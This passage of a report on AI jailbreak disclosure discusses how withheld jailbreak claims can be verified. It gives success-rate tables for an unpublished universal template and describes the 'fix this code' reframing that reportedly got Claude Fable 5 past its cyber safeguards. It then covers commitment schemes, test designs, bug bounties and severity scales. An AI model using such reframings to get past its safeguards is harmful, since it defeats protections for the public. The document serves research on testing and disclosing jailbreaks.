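Rediscovering a hidden method is even harder. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. An afternoon of failed attempts is therefore weak evidence that no jailbreak exists.

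### What a failed replication means

A failed replication has at least four possible explanations, and each leaves different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The claim is false or exaggerated | The exact text fails on an unchanged open-weight model with the claimant's settings and enough tries, or plain requests had worked just as often |
| The developer changed the system | Dated logs show successes before a certain day and failures afterwards, while the text still works on an older version |
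| The tester used the wrong procedure | The claimant still succeeds on the same service that day, and the two logs show a difference in text or settings |
| The tester was unlucky | The number of tries was too small for the claimed success rate |

Running an older, public jailbreak alongside the new one on both dates also helps. If both stop working at the same time, the developer has probably strengthened the safeguards in general. If only the new one fails, the developer may have patched it specifically, or the original report may have been wrong. Only records from before the failure can distinguish these two explanations, and ideally they include successes by more than one person.

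When the method is secret, testers can't compare their procedure with the claimant's, so the claimant can blame every failure on the tester. The claimant can also say that the developer must have patched the model, which is equally hard to disprove. Either explanation may be true, but if they can excuse any failed test, surviving such tests doesn't support the claim.

### Why people withhold methods, and what it costs

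People keep jailbreaks secret mainly because others could use them before developers fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe for this reason. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

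Withholding only the exact prompt may not stop others from reproducing a jailbreak. Fang and colleagues used coding agents that turned a paper into a working attack in 28 minutes on average, and for eight of the attacks the agents had no code to copy. Publishing a detailed description is now close to releasing the attack, which is a good reason to keep descriptions general.

How long the secrecy should last depends partly on how quickly developers can respond. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If they are right, a delay of weeks or months would often be enough for closed models. No delay would be long enough for copies of open-weight models. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, has a policy of sharing unpatchable weaknesses with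 the wider community so that it can take them into account.

When the details of a jailbreak are unpublished, outsiders can't find the claimant's mistakes. Souly and colleagues could correct the Scots Gaelic result only because the published work gave enough detail for others to repeat it. Secrecy also prevents the public and policymakers from judging how serious the problem is, and other researchers from learning which defenses would help.

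Surprising claims need the most checking. Readers lose little by not seeing another combination of known tricks that works on a weakly protected model. A claim to have found an unknown internal mechanism needs much more scrutiny, which outsiders can't give it if the jailbreak is unpublished.

### A withheld prompt with detailed results

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, found a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while building research software. Barton-Cooper published detailed test results in a 2026 post but withheld the prompt. The prompt is a fixed template where a user can insert any request, so its success doesn't depend on conversational skill.

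Barton-Cooper tested it on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks from the ClearHarm set. Each model received every request with and without the template and, where possible, with its reasoning set to high and to low or off. An answer counted as a success only if it earned a perfect StrongREJECT score. The table shows the template's success rates for some of the models.

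| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |

The differences between generations are too large to be chance, and they show how easily an honest replication could fail. On Kimi K2.5, the prompt failed three times out of four with high reasoning but almost always worked with reasoning off. A tester who knew only that the claim concerned "Claude" could get a success rate of 100% or 0%, depending on which Claude model they tested.

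On Opus 4.6, the jailbreak did worse than plain requests. The model answered 15 of the plain requests, usually noting that the information was already public, but none of the requests inside the template.

Barton-Cooper also ran into the problem that models change over time. When Barton-Cooper first tried the prompt in late 2025, Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak, but in the later evaluation the prompt succeeded only 11.2% of the time. By then, there were often mentions of a warning flag for biological risk in the visible parts of the model's reasoning just before a refusal. This suggests that the developer had added safeguards, though it has not confirmed this.

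To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Barton-Cooper removed its six components one at a time. Removing the most important one lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing another made no difference on any model tested. Some of the differences may be partly due to the prompts being shorter. Barton-Cooper did not repeat this test with high reasoning or on the newest models.

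Each result in the table comes from a single run of the 179 requests. If these requests were a random sample of similar ones, the 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be uncertain by about plus or minus 7 points, and a model that scored 0 out of 179 could have a true rate as high as 1.7%. The single run also doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with repeated attempts. A language model judged the answers, and Barton-Cooper estimates that it misjudged about 1% of the apparent successes. A biologist who read some of the Gemini and Grok answers found that they gave extensive, usable detail, although some instructions were incomplete or wrong.

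The settings are public, so outsiders with access to the same models and requests could repeat the plain condition. They still have to trust Barton-Cooper's results with the template.

FAR.AI's separate tests give some indirect support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports a weak result for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a strong one for a recent Claude model. The results differ for Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply, while Barton-Cooper's prompt succeeded only once across two runs. The failure of one prompt is little evidence that a model resists others.

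Barton-Cooper doesn't claim to have found a new mechanism. A search of earlier work showed that others had already documented every component of the prompt, and only the combination was new. Barton-Cooper's claim is therefore fairly easy to believe on limited evidence. Amer makes a much more surprising claim and gives much less detail about the tests.

### The minimum record

Researchers can lose important details even when they have nothing to hide. Nguyen and colleagues report that the thesis their paper is based on did not fully specify which answers each judge had scored and left a step out of the StrongREJECT formula. People rarely remember such details months later, so a claimant should record them during the tests.

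A claimant can release everything in this table without revealing the method:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full model name and version, the provider, whether the test used the app or the developer interface, and any notice that another model had replied |
| Dates | The day and time of every run, including the first and last success |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning level, memory and tools, and whether the tester controlled the system prompt or the start of the answer |
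| Attempts | The number of tries for each request, the number of turns in each conversation, and the rule for when to stop |
| Failures | Every refusal, filter block, empty reply and useless answer, with the request that produced it |
| Baseline | Results for the same requests sent plainly to the same version, with the same settings and number of tries |
| Scoring | Who or what judged the answers, the exact instructions, the threshold for success, and how the claimant chose among several answers |

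The claimant should also keep the exact prompts, the complete conversations and the unedited answers, even if they stay private. If the developer later changes the model, those files may be the only evidence left.

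## How can a withheld jailbreak be verified without publishing it?

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that the public had not seen. The people who had read the report on it disagreed about what it showed and had no agreed test for settling it.

### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a shutdown could cost it money. Amazon declined to discuss the calls.

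Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to do so in a 1 p.m. call, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

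Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so the government's reasons come mostly from officials' comments. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration saw models at the level of Mythos as a national security threat, and other models as below that level. The government was therefore probably worried mainly that users could get past the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of what the first outputs obtained that way were. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites one source who says Anthropic brushed off the initial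 concerns, and another, close to the company, who says it received no details and never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It also wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order, but it apparently had no confirmation that this was the right document.

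Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the Amazon researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the patches, which took several manual steps. Moussouris told Axios that defenders need AI models to do exactly this, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but Willison, in a separate post, quotes *The Atlantic* as reporting that the company was not paying her.

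The published descriptions of the finding differ. On June 12, Anthropic described a few minor flaws that were already known, while Moussouris says that the researchers had planted some of them in new code. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a type of output the classifiers are supposed to block. But a script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack that the patch should stop, so the same output can look like routine defense or a bypass.

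Anthropic also tried the tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the researchers used it only on easy flaws, weaker models would match Fable 5 whether or not the technique also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-level model could find. To answer the government's concern, someone had to try the technique on much harder code. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the outputs in the report.

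Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of that verdict from Anthropic, which Fortune values at roughly $1 trillion and which badly needed its best product back. CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the department that issued the order.

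The lifting of the controls does not show who was right, because the government got the fix it had asked for and Anthropic never changed its view that the finding was minor.

### Sealing the method

Most claimants have much less influence than Amazon, and few can get a hearing from officials. But anyone can prove that they had a particular method on a particular date without showing it to anyone. The claimant writes the method in a file, generates a long random number called a nonce, and puts both through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number:

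commitment = H(method ‖ nonce)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end. The claimant posts the commitment somewhere that reliably records the date, and keeps the file and the nonce private. Changing one comma in the file would produce a different number, and finding a second file that gives the same number is impractical. When the claimant later shows the file and nonce to a tester, the tester repeats the calculation. If the numbers match, the wording has not changed since the posting.

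Without the nonce, a short prompt would be easy to guess. The Amazon technique reportedly came down to three words, which appear in the headline of Kahn (2026), *‘Fix this code’*. There are 10¹² ways to choose three words in order from a list of 10,000, and a computer that hashes a billion phrases per second would try them all in about 17 minutes. A random 256-bit nonce makes this kind of search infeasible.

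A commitment proves only the date and the wording. The sealed method might be useless, or someone else might have invented it. A claimant could also seal 100 prompts and later open only the one that worked. The tester should therefore ask claimants how many commitments they have made, and treat any they didn't declare as a warning sign.

Sealing the method and the predictions in separate files, each with its own nonce, lets the claimant reveal the predictions to everyone after the test while keeping the method secret. One file could contain the method, another the success rate the claimant expects per try on each named model, and a third the internal quantity that the method supposedly changes.

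### Three arms, the same requests

The next step is to find a tester whom both the claimant and the eventual readers trust. Before the claimant shares the method, the two should agree that the tester will publish the commitment, the model version, the number of requests and tries, the scoring rules, and the success rates, none of which reveals the method. The tester must be free to publish a failure, since readers would otherwise hear only about successes.

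Testing a withheld jailbreak on a closed model exposes the method to the model's developer, because every prompt passes through the developer's computers, which may store it. Amer has already used the undisclosed method on models from several companies, so those companies may already have a copy without knowing which conversations contain it. Withholding the method can still keep it from the public.

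This also means that a developer could patch the model halfway through the test. The tester should use a dated version that the developer agrees not to change, including its filters, or an open-weight model. The tester should also mix the different kinds of prompt in random order, so that any change to the system affects all of them about equally.

The claimant must not see the test requests in advance, or the method could contain help with those particular requests. The tester can write new requests after the claimant has posted the commitment, checking that they are prohibited and that experts can grade the answers. Amazon's planted flaws had a similar advantage because nobody had published them, so a model could not remember them, and because the researchers knew the right answers.

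The tester then gives the model each request in three ways: plainly, with a known public technique, and with the claimed method, using the same number of tries for each. The tester should choose the public technique on a separate set of requests, because picking the best of ten on the test requests would favor whichever technique got lucky.

Suppose the test uses 100 requests with five tries each, and an answer counts if any of the five succeeds. These results are invented:

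| Arm | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 |
| Public technique | 55 |
| Claimed method | 70 |

The gap between 4 and 70 leaves no doubt that the method works. The gap between 55 and 70 needs a closer look. Both techniques faced the same 100 requests, so the informative ones are those where only one of them succeeded. Say the claimed method alone succeeded on 25 and the public technique alone on 10. If the two were equally good, each of these 35 requests would be a coin toss, and the chance of 25 or more going to the claimed method would be:

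P(25 or more out of 35) ≈ 0.008

That is about 1 in 120, so the claimed method is probably better than the public one on requests like these.

A withheld jailbreak that outperforms public ones is not necessarily a new kind of attack. Developers train their models against public jailbreaks, so a new combination of old tricks may work better only because nobody has patched it yet. Preparation also affects the result. Amer refined one method over 13 months, so a public technique copied straight from a paper would be a weak comparison. A careful tester would first spend some time adapting the public technique to the model.

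The people or programs that judge the answers should not know which arm produced them. Removing the prompts is not always enough, because a role-play jailbreak may leave its character's voice in the answer. The tester can check by asking the judges to guess the arm. If they guess much better than chance, the scoring was not blind, and a second set of judges should grade the same answers on accuracy alone.

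A method that needs a skilled person to carry it out is harder to test. The claimant can hold the conversations while the tester supplies the requests one at a time and records everything. This would show that the claimant can jailbreak the model, but a stranger would have to repeat the test from the sealed instructions to show that the written method works for anyone else. Amer's fixed document avoids this difficulty because software can send it.

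### Adding a test of the internal claim

The steps above do not show why the method works. If the claimant says it exploits a particular internal mechanism, the tester must also run all three arms on an open-weight model and record the activations. The sealed prediction should specify the model, layer, token position, and the direction or component that matters. The tester then runs the patching tests described earlier on both the claimed method and the public technique, restoring that component to see whether refusals return.

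The tester can keep the prompt secret and still publish the share of refusals that returned. The raw recordings must also stay secret, because someone who has them may be able to reconstruct the prompt.

Like Amer, some claimants may also want to hide the mechanism. The tester could then announce only whether the sealed prediction was correct. Readers would learn much less, because they could not look for the same effect in other jailbreaks or notice if the tester had left out an important control.

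If the method fails on every open-weight model, only the developer of a model it works on could test the claim about internal processing.

### Who could run the test

| Tester | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has the server records and can examine a closed model's activations | Gains from calling the finding minor |
| A government institute | Can get early access to models and handle dangerous material | May be party to the dispute, and may not publish |
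| An independent evaluator | Can apply one method to many companies' models | Depends on developers for access and often for work |
| A clearing house | Can inform every affected developer at once | Does not yet exist for AI in full |

The Fable 5 case shows why the developer should not be the only tester. Anthropic was best placed to find out what the Amazon technique could do, since it could compare Fable 5 with the less restricted Mythos 5, but it also had the most to lose from a bad result.

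CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing US process to take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants, test them on models from across the industry and decide when to disclose them. Trying variants would have addressed the main gap in the published evidence on Fable 5. The skills for this work exist in government. According to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The NSA's role may deter some claimants, though, because the agency also breaks into foreign computer systems and might have a use for a working jailbreak.

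*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that an independent group, FAR.AI, can compare several companies' models and publish unflattering results. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, which gives it useful contacts and a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says developers still dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

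An independent evaluator with an open-weight model is probably the best choice for testing a claim like Amer's, because no developer has to cooperate and the evaluator has no product that a negative result would protect. If a jailbreak works only on a closed system with filters, the evaluator would need the developer's help to keep the system unchanged during testing, and a government institute may be better able to get that help.

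### Where a claimant can report a jailbreak today

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers have few safe ways to report what they find. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave's organization could benefit from the system they propose, but their descriptions of each company's rules are specific enough to check.

Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programs that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on undisclosed criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages.

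Such an agreement could block the whole procedure above, because a claimant who signs one may not be allowed to show the method to an independent tester or to publish a success rate while withholding the prompt. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it is unclear whether the claimant may warn that company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a dangerous jailbreak should stay secret until the developer has had time to fix it, but they see no need for permanent secrecy. They propose confidentiality agreements that cover the full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, goes further and questions why anyone would sign such an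 agreement just to tell a company about its faults.

Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, launched after the suspension, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program does not pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programs to outside pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous than cybersecurity ones. Another possible reason is that a biology jailbreak stays dangerous if it also works on open-weight models, which nobody can patch.

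Other developers offered less:

- **Google** says that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks and relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no way to describe a method, only to complain about a particular answer.
- **SpaceXAI** excludes model behavior from its bounty program and gives an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.
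- **Meta** excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may leave some reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular case. Researchers also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the promises not to sue that protect people who report ordinary software flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

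### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has been a neutral intermediary for reports of flaws in ordinary software. It accepts a report, contacts every affected company, and arranges a period of secrecy while they prepare fixes. It then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding.

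Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI. It would grade each jailbreak by one published standard, tell all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and credit and pay the finder once the waiting period ends. It would also publish how often each model is jailbroken and how long the fixes take.

Longpre and colleagues had made related proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for legal protection for researchers, a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, and standard flaw reports that let recipients reproduce and rank the problem. A standard report could include most of the minimum record described earlier, with the commitment in place of the prompt.

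Part of this now exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July 2026 a group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. It is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to respond. Someone still has to test the reported jailbreak by running the three arms, and testing a claimed internal mechanism would require people who can record and change the model's activations.

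The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives developers a private channel for sharing jailbreaks. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, and its *Progress Update* reports that they have since done so. A jailbreak that one member receives can therefore reach the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the channel, since outsiders cannot tell whether a particular report got through.

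### Rating how dangerous a jailbreak is

In the Fable 5 dispute, the two sides lacked a common measure of severity as well as a common test. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

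- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. People can raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

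Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have scored high, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Because AI models are improving quickly, a jailbreak's rating could drop within months even if neither the prompt nor the model changes.

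The zero rule would probably have decided the Amazon case. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the finding was CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use. The government could still have objected that the assessor should score everything the technique can unlock, not just the examples its finders tried. The scale gives the two sides better terms for this argument, but someone would still need to test what the technique can unlock beyond those examples.

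Withholding a jailbreak also lowers its score, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but the score has to change as soon as the method leaks.

CNAS had proposed its own four measures a few days before, and they overlap only partly with Anthropic's.

| What an assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
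|---|---|---|
| What does it provide that other tools do not? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work in long conversations and tasks? | No separate score | Depth |
| How much skill does an attacker need to use it? | Ease of weaponization | No separate score |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

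CNAS's measure of depth is a useful addition, given the early sign from Zhu and colleagues that jailbroken models do worse on longer tasks.

Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (November 10, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope, and ease of deployment. The proposal closely resembles Anthropic's draft. An industry group's backing makes competing developers more likely to use the same terms, but they would still be grading their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose appeals to an independent expert to address this problem.

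These scales are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two later systems. One of these, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Security teams found that they needed both a severity score and a likelihood estimate, because attackers never exploit many of the severe flaws. A jailbreak's severity rating should also come with a success rate and the number of tries, since many jailbreaks work only some of the time.

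None of these scales tests a claim about mechanism. Two prompts that elicit the same help, equally easily and on the same range of tasks, get the same rating even if one relies on a persuasive story and the other suppresses a particular group of attention heads. A jailbreak that revealed a new way for refusal to fail would be rated CJS-0 if it produced only what a search engine can find, even though researchers might learn a great deal from it.

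Mechanism can matter at one point in Anthropic's draft, where assessors may raise the level of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and would take a long time to fix. A claimant might argue that an internal mechanism makes a technique unusually hard to patch, but an assessor would need the activation tests or a record of failed fixes before raising the level for that reason.
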